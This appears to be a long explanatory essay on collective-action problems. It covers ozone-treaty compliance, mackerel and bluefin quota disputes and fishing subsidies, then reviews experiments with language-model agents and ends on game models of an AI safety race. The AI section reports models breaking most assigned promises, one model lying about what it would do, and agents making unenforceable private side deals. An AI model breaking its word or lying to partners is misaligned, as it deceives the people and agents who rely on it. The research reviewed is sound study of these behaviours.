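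The rise had lasted about six years, and most of it was gone within two years of the announcement. Publicity may not explain all of the decline, because production may have started to fall before May 2018. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions of two related chemicals in eastern China, one of them an ingredient of CFC-11, began to fall a year or two before CFC-11 emissions did. New foam also still holds some of the illegal gas, up to 112,000 tons in eastern China, which will leak out over decades.

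Nobody imposed a trade penalty on China. Small companies that the government had failed to control were responsible for the breach, and the government had little to gain by protecting them once outsiders could trace it to a few provinces. A treaty that limits something less visible, such as a laboratory's private conduct, would have no equivalent of the air measurements at Jeju that helped locate this breach.

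### Gases that still don't add up

Luke Western and colleagues reported in 2023 that emissions of five lesser-known CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020. Three of them can escape from factories that make substitutes for CFCs, and the other two have no known source. The protocol allows companies to make controlled chemicals as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that very little gets out. The emissions are small for now, but the treaty does not limit them.

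Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs and HCFCs, don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In the Kigali Amendment of October 2016, the protocol's members agreed to cut HFC use by 80–85% over about three decades, which could avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. Most industrialised countries began cutting in 2019. Most developing countries, including China, had to freeze their use in 2024, and India and some other hot countries have until 2028 to do so.

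The amendment also requires factories to destroy HFC-23, an unwanted by-product, as far as practicable. In 2024 Ben Adam and colleagues used air measurements to estimate that the world had emitted about 14,000 tons in 2023, less than the 17,300 tons of 2019 but about five times what governments had reported for 2021. Measurements near eastern China showed a similar gap. As with CFC-11, members' reports had not revealed the problem, but HFC-23 emissions have fallen more slowly since it became known.

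The ozone layer is recovering. In March 2025 Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues reported with 95% confidence that falling levels of ozone-depleting chemicals, rather than natural variation in the weather, explained the improvement over Antarctica. The World Meteorological Organization said in September 2025 that most of the world should return to 1980 ozone levels by around 2040, and Antarctica by around 2066.

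Kigali also offers a partial test of the trade ban. Article 4 extends the ban to HFCs, but members postponed this extension until 2033. More than 160 parties had already joined by September 2025, so an agreement of this kind can evidently attract most countries without a ban in force. They may have joined because of the fund, or because they expected the ban and saw no reason to wait.

The American decision again fits both explanations. The US Senate, which had unanimously opposed a treaty like Kyoto, approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022. Chemical and air-conditioning companies lobbied for it. They had already invested in replacements for HFCs and warned that they would eventually lose access to foreign markets if the United States stayed out.

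## Mackerel and other fish stocks shared by a few states

Nearly 200 governments take part in the ozone and climate treaties, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the number of parties. Far fewer share the mackerel of the North-East Atlantic. The EU, the UK, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland have it in their own waters, and Russia catches it mostly in international waters. Negotiators for the six coastal parties have met in London every autumn since at least 2024, and they all use the same scientific advice. If bargaining costs were the main obstacle to agreements, these governments should have agreed on how to divide the catch, but they have not done so since mackerel spread north around 2007.

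### From a stock estimate to a quota

A total allowable catch is the weight of fish that all boats together may take from a stock in a year. Governments agree on the total and divide it into national shares, and each government divides its share among its own boats. If the total is 300,000 tons and a country has 10%, its boats may land 30,000 tons.

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body of marine scientists, advises on the total catch. Its advice for 2026, *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025), starts from a fishing rate of 0.191, which removes roughly a sixth of the main adult age groups in a year. ICES advises that rate when at least 4.12 million tons of mackerel are old enough to spawn, and lowers it in proportion when the spawning stock is smaller. It estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tons in 2025, so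 it advised a rate of 0.191 × 2.74/4.12, or 0.127, which meant a catch of 299,010 tons.

But the stock was also below a critical limit of 3.07 million tons, the lowest level that has produced good numbers of young fish. In that case ICES advises a catch small enough to give the stock a 50% chance of being back above the limit by the following year, which for 2026 was 174,357 tons. A catch of 299,010 tons would have left a 57% chance of the stock still being below the limit in 2027. Even with no fishing, the chance would have been 39%.

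The advised catch is sensitive to the number of young fish that scientists expect. According to PelAC (2026), a council of fishing companies and other interest groups that advises the EU, an ICES working group had suggested using the average for 2014–2024. The group that drafted the final advice instead used only the years from 2017 onwards, when there were fewer young fish, which reduced the advised catch from 299,010 to 174,357 tons. A government that preferred the higher figure could therefore cite a scientific calculation, though one that assumed more young fish.

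### Mackerel reach Iceland

Mackerel swim north every summer to feed. In 2019 Anna Olafsdottir and colleagues reported that the fish's summer range had tripled between 2007 and 2014, mainly because the stock was growing, and that the centre of the range had moved 1,650 km west and 400 km north. Icelandic boats caught 363 tons in 2005, 36,706 in 2007 and 112,286 in 2008.

Under the law of the sea, a state controls fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. States that share a stock must seek an agreement but don't have to reach one. Iceland set its own quota for the fish feeding in its waters, and the EU and Norway could accommodate it only by giving up some of their own shares. The Faroe Islands then decided that their share was also too small, and their catch rose from 14,062 tons in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. Greenland's catch rose from 62 tons in 2011 to 78,581 in 2014.

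In August 2013 the EU banned imports of Faroese herring and mackerel because of a related dispute over herring. In March 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed to divide the mackerel, and the EU lifted the ban that August. The ban may have helped bring about the deal, but the deal also gave the Faroe Islands a much larger share than before. The three parties set the total catch limit at 1.24 million tons, above the range that ICES had advised. They left 15.6% of it, about 193,000 tons, for Iceland, Greenland and Russia, whose boats caught 368,000 tons that year.

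The 2014 deal ran out at the end of 2020, as the UK left the EU's fisheries policy. Norway then raised its claim from 22.5% to 35% of the total, and its catch grew from 211,672 tons in 2020 to 270,653 in 2021. In June 2024 Norway, the UK and the Faroe Islands made a new deal. According to IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024), Norway took 31% of the total and the Faroe Islands 13.35%. The UK's quota of 203,211 tons came to 27.5%, which left about 28% for the other four parties, who had taken 42% of the catch in 2023.

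The table gives ICES's figures in thousands of tons. The last column compares the catch with the top of the advised range.

| Year | Scientific advice | Sum of quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 390–509 | 502 | 587 | 15% |
| 2008 | 349–456 | 458 | 635 | 39% |
| 2009 | 443–578 | 605 (incomplete) | 754 | 30% |
| 2010 | 527–572 | 885 | 877 | 53% |
| 2011 | 529–672 | 959 | 950 | 41% |
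| 2012 | 586–639 | 927 | 900 | 41% |
| 2013 | 497–542 | 906 | 937 | 73% |
| 2014 | 927–1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 39% |
| 2015 | 831–906 | 1,229 | 1,216 | 34% |
| 2016 | 774 | 1,057 | 1,100 | 42% |
| 2017 | 857 | 1,173 | 1,161 | 35% |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 86% |
| 2019 | 770 | 864 | 838 | 9% |
| 2020 | 922 | 1,091 | 1,032 | 12% |
| 2021 | 852 | 1,199 | 1,083 | 27% |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 32% |
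| 2023 | 782 | 1,188 | 1,057 | 35% |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 21% |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) | 31% |
| 2026 | 174 | about 390 | about 400 (forecast) | about 130% |

The 2026 row comes from later sources, and its sum of quotas is an estimate explained below. The excess in 2019 is small because ICES corrected its model that spring and more than doubled its original advice of about 318,000 tons, not because the governments showed much restraint.

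From 2010 to 2024, the catch came to 97% of the quotas that governments had set for themselves. Boats mostly kept to their national quotas, but the quotas together were too high. Better monitoring would therefore not have solved the main problem, which was that no agreement bound all the governments.

### Four parties sign and the EU stays outside

In October 2024 all six coastal parties agreed on a total catch of 576,958 tons for 2025, the amount ICES had advised. They put off deciding how to divide it, according to the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*. Their quotas and Russia's then added up to 760,714 tons, 32% more than the agreed figure.

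A year later the advice fell by 70%. In November 2025 the EU asked the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing in the region's international waters, to follow the advice. Most members refused, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Norway, UK, Iceland and Faroe Islands agree to a 48% reduction*. On 15 December the UK, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland signed their own arrangement. They chose a total of 299,010 tons and the following shares, which appear in the UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025).

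| | Share before transfers | Share after transfers | Quota for 2026 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 25.36% | 30.55% | 91,300 |
| Norway | 28.24% | 26.40% | 78,900 |
| Faroe Islands | 13.35% | 12.00% | 35,900 |
| Iceland | 12.50% | 10.50% | 31,400 |
| Together | 79.45% | 79.45% | 237,600 |

The other three parties gave the UK a little over 5% of the total under two-party agreements. The agreement between Norway and the UK, which the Scottish Government has published, deals with access for fishing boats. The transfers look like side payments made in fish. The arrangement runs through 2028 and then continues unless a party gives 12 months' notice. The signatories noted "with regret" that the six coastal parties had failed to agree despite intensive efforts.

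The deal left only 20.55% of the total, about 61,000 tons, for the EU, Greenland and Russia. The trade magazine World Fishing reported that the EU fishing industry's association, Europêche, complained that this was too little. It also reported the four signatories' response that the deal would hold the coastal states' quotas to about 107.5% of the total, compared with almost 118% without it. Since the signatories' own shares make up 79.45%, they must have expected the EU and Greenland to take about 28% of the total.

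The EU had asked for the strictest limit, a total of 174,357 tons, but ended up using 299,010 as well. This was a small race to the bottom, in which the EU loosened its limit because the others had loosened theirs. The European Commission (2026) explained in a letter that the higher total would avoid putting EU fishers at a disadvantage. If the EU had kept to the lower total, a fleet with a quarter of the stock would have caught about 44,000 tons instead of 75,000, while everyone else fished as before.

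### Free riding and the quarrel over shares

Both explanations apply to mackerel, but to different decisions. In ICES's forecasts, each extra ton caught in 2026 reduces the spawning stock in 2027 by about 0.8 tons. A country that takes a tenth of the catch keeps all of any extra ton it catches but bears roughly a tenth of the loss. This gives every government a reason to free ride by setting its own quota too high, whatever the others do, as in the laboratory games with a shared resource.

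The governments can't fix this by treaty because they disagree over shares. They agree fairly easily on the total catch, but the four signatories' 79.45%, the 28% they expected the EU and Greenland to take, and the 22.5% Russia took for itself in 2026 add up to 130% of it. The parties disagree about whether a share should depend on where the fish swim, who caught them in the past or who depends on them most, and each prefers the rule that suits it. To get back to 100%, each would have to give up 23% of its claim.

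They could do that temporarily while they keep arguing. If every party cut its quota by the same 23% for a year, the catch would match the total and nobody's relative position would change. They have not done so in more than fifteen years of overfishing, which suggests that the dispute doesn't fully explain their failure to act. One reason may be that past catches count as evidence in the next negotiation, so a government that cuts its catch alone loses fish now and may weaken its claim later.

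No party to this dispute has the kind of veto that Russia and the EU had over the climate text in Antalya. Three parties made a deal without the others in 2014 and again in 2024, and four did in 2025. The parties left out could still undo much of the benefit by fishing.

Easier negotiation would help little here. The parties have been meeting for years, they work from the same data, and their texts are very short. Software might propose a new way to divide the fish, but the problem is that each extra percentage point for one party has to come from another.

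### A limit for Russia

In June 2026 all NEAFC members except Russia adopted measures against Russian mackerel fishing, after a proposal by the EU. The European Commission's account is in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). Russia had set itself a 2026 quota of 67,548 tons, which the Commission gives as 22.5% of the total. That implies a total of about 300,000 tons, so the Commission measured Russia's share against the four-party figure, not the scientific advice. Adding Russia's quota to 107.5% of 299,010 tons gives the table's estimate of 390,000 tons.

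The measures limit Russian catches in international waters to 1,495 tons, or 0.5% of the total. ICES reports that Russia used to take about 90% of its mackerel there. However, Russia objected to the measures, so under NEAFC's rules it is not bound by them. The other members therefore bar their own vessels from refueling Russian boats that exceed the limit or taking fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also apply the restrictions in their own waters and close their ports to Russian vessels carrying mackerel above the limit.

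The measures took effect on 28 August 2026. The EU had already started applying them on 3 July and turned vessels away from its ports during the summer, according to The Brussels Times (2026). How much Russia will lose is unclear, because it can land the fish at home and send its own tankers. The Commission also says that Russian vessels transfer fish at sea more than 100 times a year without proper monitoring.

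The Faroe Islands still exchange fishing quotas with Russia. Under their agreement for 2027, Russia gets 4,959 tons of mackerel, 758 more than in 2026, along with blue whiting and herring. Faroese boats get 7,300 tons of cod and some other fish in Russian waters, according to Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027* (2026). The Faroese government is keeping its ban on two Russian shipping companies.

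The Commission blames Russia in particular for years of overfishing, and says Russia's share is now almost five times what it was in 2004. ICES's catch figures don't support this. Russian boats took 7.5% of the catch in 2004, so by that measure Russia's share has tripled. They took about 10% between 2010 and 2024. Russia's 2026 quota is smaller in tons than its catch in any year from 2011 to 2024. Its share grew because the other parties cut their quotas more.

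Russia was also the easiest member to penalise. The EU already had sanctions against it, including limits on fish imports, so the others lost little from a port ban. A port ban may not lead to an agreement, though. In January 2011 the EU announced a ban on Icelandic boats landing mackerel in its ports, but Iceland did not join a sharing deal until December 2025.

### Why the stock improved

In September 2026 ICES doubled its mackerel catch advice to 352,938 tons for 2027. The Scottish industry took this as proof that the governments had been right to set the higher total for 2026. Ian Gatt, who chairs a group representing the industry's catchers and processors, said the improvement "vindicates the decision-making process" (Strong 2026, *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase*).

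In *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, gave two reasons for the change. Governments had roughly halved the catch, to an expected 400,000 tons, and a fair number of two-year-old fish had joined the spawning stock. Together these kept the stock at 3.2 million tons, just above the critical limit.

ICES's forecasts from the year before suggest that the young fish mattered more. ICES had expected a spawning stock of 2.65 million tons in 2026 if boats caught as much as in 2025, and 2.78 million if they caught nothing. The new estimate is about 400,000 tons higher than the forecast with no fishing. A year's catch has little effect on that year's spawning stock, because the fish spawn before the boats take most of the quota. Some of the difference may also be a correction, since scientists re-estimate the whole stock every year.

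By the same forecasts, catching 400,000 tons instead of 755,000 in 2026 should leave about 290,000 tons more spawning mackerel in 2027. So the cut was worthwhile, but it can't have caused most of the improvement the industry was celebrating. The limit on Russia certainly didn't, because it came into force months after the fish had spawned.

Even if everybody follows the advice for 2027, the stock has a 33% risk of falling below the critical limit in 2028, according to Are Salthaug, the Norwegian institute's mackerel scientist. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) reports that following the advice would also mean catching 11% less than in 2026, because the 2026 catch was so far above what ICES had recommended.

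The six coastal parties met in London on 20–22 October 2026. They accepted the new total but again failed to agree on shares, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*, a Russian trade report. A week earlier, talks on blue whiting and herring ended the same way. If the coastal parties still claim 107.5% of the total, they will catch about 379,000 tons in 2027, not counting Russia's catch.

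### Bluefin tuna

Atlantic bluefin tuna were in worse trouble in the 2000s than mackerel are now, but they have since recovered. For 2007, the governments in the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) set a catch limit of 29,500 tons for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, although its scientists had advised 15,000 or less. The scientists later estimated that boats had caught about 61,000 tons that year.

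From 2008 ICCAT put pressure on fishing states by requiring a catch document for every consignment. The fishing vessel's government had to validate the document, and members were not supposed to import fish without it. In 2009 Monaco added to the pressure by proposing a ban on international trade in bluefin under the treaty on endangered species. Japan bought most of the catch, so a ban would have closed the main market. That November, four months before the vote, ICCAT cut its limit for 2010 from a planned 19,950 tons to 13,500. The proposal lost by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions, but ICCAT still kept the limit near 13,000 tons until 2014.

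By 2023 the limit was 40,570 tons. In November 2026 Norway won changes to the international rules, making bluefin fishing easier for its boats, according to ABC Nyheter's *Makrellstørje-fisket blir tilpasset norske forhold* (2026).

Luck played a part here too, because an unusually large number of bluefin hatched in 2003, before the strict catch limits. But from 2007 ICCAT banned landing most fish under 30 kg, which let many of the 2003 fish grow old enough to breed. A large hatch probably helps most when rules stop boats from catching the young fish straight away. The bluefin limits were strict before the recovery was visible, whereas the mackerel parties cut their catch only once the stock had fallen below its critical limit.

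ICCAT also had an existing list of national shares, which the mackerel parties lack. Some members, such as Turkey, disputed their shares, but when ICCAT halved the total quota, most national quotas fell in proportion without a new negotiation over shares. ICCAT never fully controlled the bluefin trade. In 2018 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that it had helped break up a ring trading illegally in bluefin, and estimated the illegal trade at twice the volume of the legal one.

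### Ships that change flags and subsidies that continue

On the high seas, a ship is subject mainly to the laws of the country whose flag it flies. An owner who dislikes a fishing limit can become a free rider, without moving the boat or the crew, by registering the ship in a country that never accepted the limit. The ship is then said to fly a flag of convenience.

In the 1990s many vessels caught Atlantic bluefin under the flags of Belize, Honduras and Panama, which were not members of ICCAT. In 1996 ICCAT told its members to stop importing bluefin from those countries, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. Panama joined in 1998 and Honduras in 2001, and ICCAT lifted its bans on both, though some owners moved their ships to other registries. Since 2016 a separate treaty has required its members to refuse port services to ships involved in illegal fishing, whatever their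 flag. NEAFC's measures against Russia work in a similar way.

Governments also subsidise their fishing fleets. Rashid Sumaila and colleagues estimated that these subsidies totalled $35 billion in 2018, of which $22 billion, for such things as cheap fuel and new boats, helped fleets catch more. A country that ends its subsidies alone mostly leaves more fish for subsidised rivals.

Members of the World Trade Organization began negotiating limits on fishing subsidies in 2001 and adopted an agreement in June 2022, which entered into force in September 2025. It forbids subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks without measures to rebuild them, and for fishing on the high seas where no regional body sets rules. It binds only the members that have accepted it. Rules on subsidies that expand fleets were harder to agree on, and they failed at a ministerial meeting in 2024, where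 decisions needed consensus and India wanted long exemptions for developing countries. If members don't adopt such rules within four years of the agreement's entry into force, the whole agreement lapses unless they decide to keep it.

The existing rules would probably change little for mackerel. The agreement treats a stock as overfished only if the coastal state where the fishing takes place, or the regional body in charge, recognises it as such, so the governments that set the quotas also help decide whether the ban on subsidies applies.

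## Experiments with AI agents for which talk is almost free

Countries that share a fish stock can negotiate every year, but each meeting requires flights, staff and instructions from a minister. AI agents that run on language models, the software behind chatbots, can exchange messages at almost no cost. Researchers have had these agents play games used in laboratory experiments with people, which helps to show whether cheap negotiation is enough for cooperation.

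### Breaking a promise when it pays

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six games with three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly promised to do, then asked what it would actually do. Each game lasted one round, and breaking a promise carried no penalty. They gave each model every distinct combination of promises five times and used its most common answer to each.

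The models broke 56.6% of the promises. Some of these breaches hurt nobody. In one game, players choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. A player who promised 5 when the others promised 2 gains by dropping to 2, and the others lose nothing. When models could gain by breaking a promise, they did so 73% of the time if it would harm nobody and 38% of the time if it would harm the group.

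The public goods game is closer to free riding, because every profitable breach harms the other players. Each of three players can give up to 5 tokens. If one gives nothing and the other two give all 5, the first ends with 10 tokens and the others with 5 each. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and the larger of two Qwen3 models broke 83% of their promises. The rest were promises to give nothing, so these four models broke every promise to contribute. The smaller Qwen3 model kept all of its promises.

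The experimenters assigned these promises to the models. Shi and colleagues expect that models that break assigned promises would also break their own, but a model might treat a promise it had written itself differently. The prompt also told each model that its goal was to maximise its final payout, which an honest player could hardly do in a game that ends after one round.

### Where talk helped

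Other experiments let the agents write their own messages, and cooperation rose. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) ran 19,200 pairs of agents through ten rounds each of four games, using four small models that anyone can download. In half of the pairs, each agent sent one non-binding sentence before every round. Messages raised the rate at which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game, and also raised payoffs.

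Much of this effect seems to have little to do with trust, so it supports cheap talk less strongly than it first appears to. Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time, and many simply alternated. Messages cut the rate of change to 18.9%. The rate fell by 46 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and by 44 in a game where cooperating is best whatever the partner does, so nobody needs a promise. The messages mainly made erratic models steadier, and the effect was far larger in two of the models than in the others.

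*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) compared six families of models and also found that talk helped. Average cooperation rose from 59% without communication to 92% when agents could send public messages. Grok's rate rose from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen reached only 62% even when agents could use every channel, and often lied about what it would do. With private messages alone, average cooperation was 70%, and Gemini cooperated less (31.5%) than with no messages at all (55.5%). The researchers think private channels let agents make side deals and promises that nobody could enforce, while public messages created norms that the group followed.

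These results are less surprising given that people also cooperate more after talking. They show that talk can matter even without enforcement. But the gains depend heavily on the model, and cooperation that comes from a model's tendencies may disappear when a company trains a new version.

### A group with punishments and one without

An earlier experiment let agents choose whether to join a group with enforcement. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds without exchanging messages. In each round, every agent first joined one of two groups, each with its own common pot. It then decided how many of 20 tokens to put into the pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. In one group, members could also spend a token to take three away from another member or give another member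 one.

The prompt did not tell the agents to maximise their earnings. The table gives averages for some of the models. An agent counts as a free rider in any round when it gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Tokens given | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |
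| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |

The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their explanations often drew on game theory, and o1-mini's included the argument that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. People who played a similar game in 2006 gave 18.3 tokens on average, and nearly all of them had moved to the group with sanctions by the end. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite.

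The o3-mini result shows how sanctions can destroy more than they gain. If no agent gave tokens or punished another, each would earn 40 tokens a round. Giving 12.6 tokens should raise that to about 47.5, so punishments must have destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent in each round. Ostrom's human groups also lost most of their gains when they fined one another without first agreeing on a limit. The o3-mini result comes from a single run, though, while the team ran most of the other models five times.

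Recent results suggest that the contrast between reasoning models and others is out of date. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, with and without reasoning, on four games that included the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In games played once with no added rules, every model defected every time.

### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both sign a contract that requires a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

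A mediator can achieve the same without moving any money. Players may let it choose for them. If both do, it cooperates on behalf of both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Letting the mediator choose is therefore a conditional commitment to cooperate, and doing so is never worse than playing alone.

Contracts and mediation raised cooperation more than repeating the game or publishing each player's record. The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating under these rules. In a simulated population where the more profitable models spread, cooperation under the rules increased. Competition therefore need not reduce cooperation if somebody enforces the rules.

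Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, asked whether agents could write such contracts themselves. They start from the claim that AI agents will make bargaining almost free, but argue that agents also need a way to commit themselves. In their game, two copies of a model each try to cross a board of red and blue squares, and every step uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and one who doesn't scores nothing. Six models each played on 80 boards, mostly once with each type of contract.

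Without a contract, players could promise to pay for each other's later steps but could break those promises. Pairs earned 77% of the highest possible joint score. The researchers then let them negotiate for up to eight turns before play and offered three kinds of contract. The first was a machine-readable list of the squares each player would pay for. Software made the payments, and a player who couldn't pay scored zero. The second was written in ordinary language, and a separate model decided at each step whether it applied. The third let players promise a share of their final points.

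The list of squares raised the joint score to 89%. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the list, 61% without a contract, and 46% with the ordinary-language contract. Agents with ordinary-language contracts offered fewer further trades and often cited the contract as a reason not to trade, even when it didn't cover all the steps they needed. Agents had the same chance to negotiate before either kind of contract, so extra talk alone can't explain why the list worked better.

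Contracts mostly helped the weaker party. On 40 boards, the red player could finish alone while the blue player needed help. A deal could often have helped both. If red paid for one of blue's steps and blue paid for two of red's, red's score would rise from 70 to 75 and blue's from 0 to 65. Without contracts, no model found a deal on any of these boards that left both players better off than playing alone. The list of squares raised blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change red's, so a company in red's position would have little reason to sign.

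### Why the marketplace agents avoided contracts

Contracts did much worse in a larger simulation. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026), 18 copies of the DeepSeek-V3 model traded for 200 rounds. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 in utility for each unit it made and gained 3 for each unit of the other two goods it consumed. Agents could accept a trade, take the goods and deliver nothing. They could send private and public messages, and they remembered how partners had behaved. Their prompt stated that they had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise their own utility.

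The researchers ran the market once with messages only and once with each of seven added rules. They also introduced programmed cheats that never delivered, four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The table shows the average honest agent's total utility.

| Rule added to free messages | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
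| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut links with cheats | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Punishment at one's own expense | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best because it was free, took one action and guaranteed delivery if both sides used it. Delegating to the mediator removed only the option to cheat, so an honest agent lost nothing by doing it. Agents used the mediator for 58% of trades.

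A contract needed a proposal, a review, a signature and then delivery, and a party that broke it paid a penalty of 6. Agents rejected or ignored 30% of the 4,817 contracts that others proposed, and signatories broke 21% of those that came due. Agents made only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could send messages but not sign contracts. Ng and Shen suggest that agents saw the penalty as a risk to themselves, especially as they could trade directly without one. Honest agents who already had reliable partners gained little from enforcement. The extra steps also discouraged trade, so bargaining costs mattered a little even when talk was almost free.

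The conflict with the results of Tewolde and colleagues may arise because the agents had different protections against cheating. In a game played once, a contract may be the only protection, whereas agents in a market of 200 rounds can remember who cheated and deal with others instead.

Punishing a cheat took 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target, while every agent that might have traded with the target shared the benefit. Ng and Shen conclude that agents left the punishing to others. This explains why punishment didn't stop the cheats but not why agents did so much worse than with messages alone, because agents lose nothing from an option that nobody uses. Agents that could punish were already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Some of them may have punished honest partners, but one run isn't enough to tell.

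Each rule was run only once, so the smaller differences between rules are also unreliable. Ng and Shen later replaced the programmed cheats with language-model agents instructed to do damage. The first version of these agents raised honest agents' utility by 14%, about the same as mediation's lead over the next-best rule. The most harmful version lowered it by 13%, partly by sending free messages that cited real trades and added claims about a partner's motives that nobody could check. In rounds 51–100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%.

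### The same model under different instructions

A model that cooperates in one experiment can break many of its promises in another. Llama-3.3-70B gave 94% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita's game, which had repeated rounds and sanctions and did not tell agents to pursue their own payoff. In Shi's public goods game, played once by agents told to maximise their payout, it broke about 40% of its promises. The smaller Qwen3 model kept its promises most often of the nine models that Shi and colleagues tested, breaking 29% over all six games. On the coloured boards, a Qwen model of the same size broke 94% of its promises to pay for a partner's step, though it may have broken some because it ran out of chips.

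The wording of the prompt does not fully explain whether agents cooperate. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules of their game and retold it as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still cooperated and o1-mini still defected. But nobody has varied the model, the prompt, the number of rounds and the penalties in one experiment, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

### Agents that act for somebody else

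A firm that uses an agent will normally want it to serve the firm. Wyse and colleagues give the example of a person who shares banking details with an agent and would not want it to give the money away, however good the cause. Telling an agent to maximise its own payoff is therefore a fair, if crude, model of how companies might use agents. A firm whose generous agent kept losing money to selfish ones would probably change its instructions or replace it. So cooperation that persists when agents are told to maximise their own payoffs is better evidence about real markets than cooperation that depends on a model's tendency to be generous.

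The results are much weaker evidence of whether the firms themselves would cheat. An agent that breaks a promise in a game played once loses nothing, but a company may lose customers, face a lawsuit or need the same partner next year. Its managers may also care about keeping their word. In several of the experiments, every player was a copy of the same model, whereas firms will use different models.

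The contracts and mediators also had an advantage that most real agreements lack, because the software controlled everything the players owned and had an exact record of what each player had done. It could take chips or points from anyone who broke the terms. That is realistic for payments between online businesses, but even when negotiating is easy, a program can't seize fish from a Russian trawler or monitor what happens in another company's laboratory.

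Most of these games also lacked the kind of outsider that makes large treaties difficult, one who benefits from an agreement without joining it. Each board had only two players, and each contract in the market covered only one pair of traders. In Guzman Piedrahita's game, agents who avoided the group with sanctions got no share of its pot, so they couldn't benefit from its members' contributions. Countries outside a climate treaty can still benefit from its members' emissions cuts.

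## Game models of the AI race

An AI company that stayed outside a safety agreement might gain more than a country outside a climate treaty, because it could also take the members' customers while they slowed down. Whether companies can solve this by talking depends on what each would do if it were sure the others would be careful.

### One race, two sizes of accident

Suppose two equally good developers compete for a market worth $10 billion, and the winner takes all of it. Each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, and if only one is fast, it wins. A careful winner never causes an accident, but a fast winner causes one 10% of the time. An accident destroys the market and costs each developer another $10 billion.

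A fast developer with a careful rival therefore expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10, or $8 billion. The table gives A's expected payoff and then B's, in billions of dollars.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −1, 8 |
| **A fast** | 8, −1 | 3.5, 3.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so A goes fast whether or not it believes B's promise to be careful. Going fast gets A 8 instead of 5 if B keeps the promise, and 3.5 instead of −1 if B breaks it.

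Now suppose that an accident costs each developer $50 billion, perhaps because governments would shut down the whole industry.

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | −5, 4 |
| **A fast** | 4, −5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

If B is careful, A now does best by being careful too. If B is fast, A still does better by going fast, because its own care would not prevent B's accident. This is an assurance game, so a credible promise from B is enough for A to be careful. The promise has to be quite credible, since A should be careful only if it thinks B is at least 82% likely to be careful. If an accident cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 43%.

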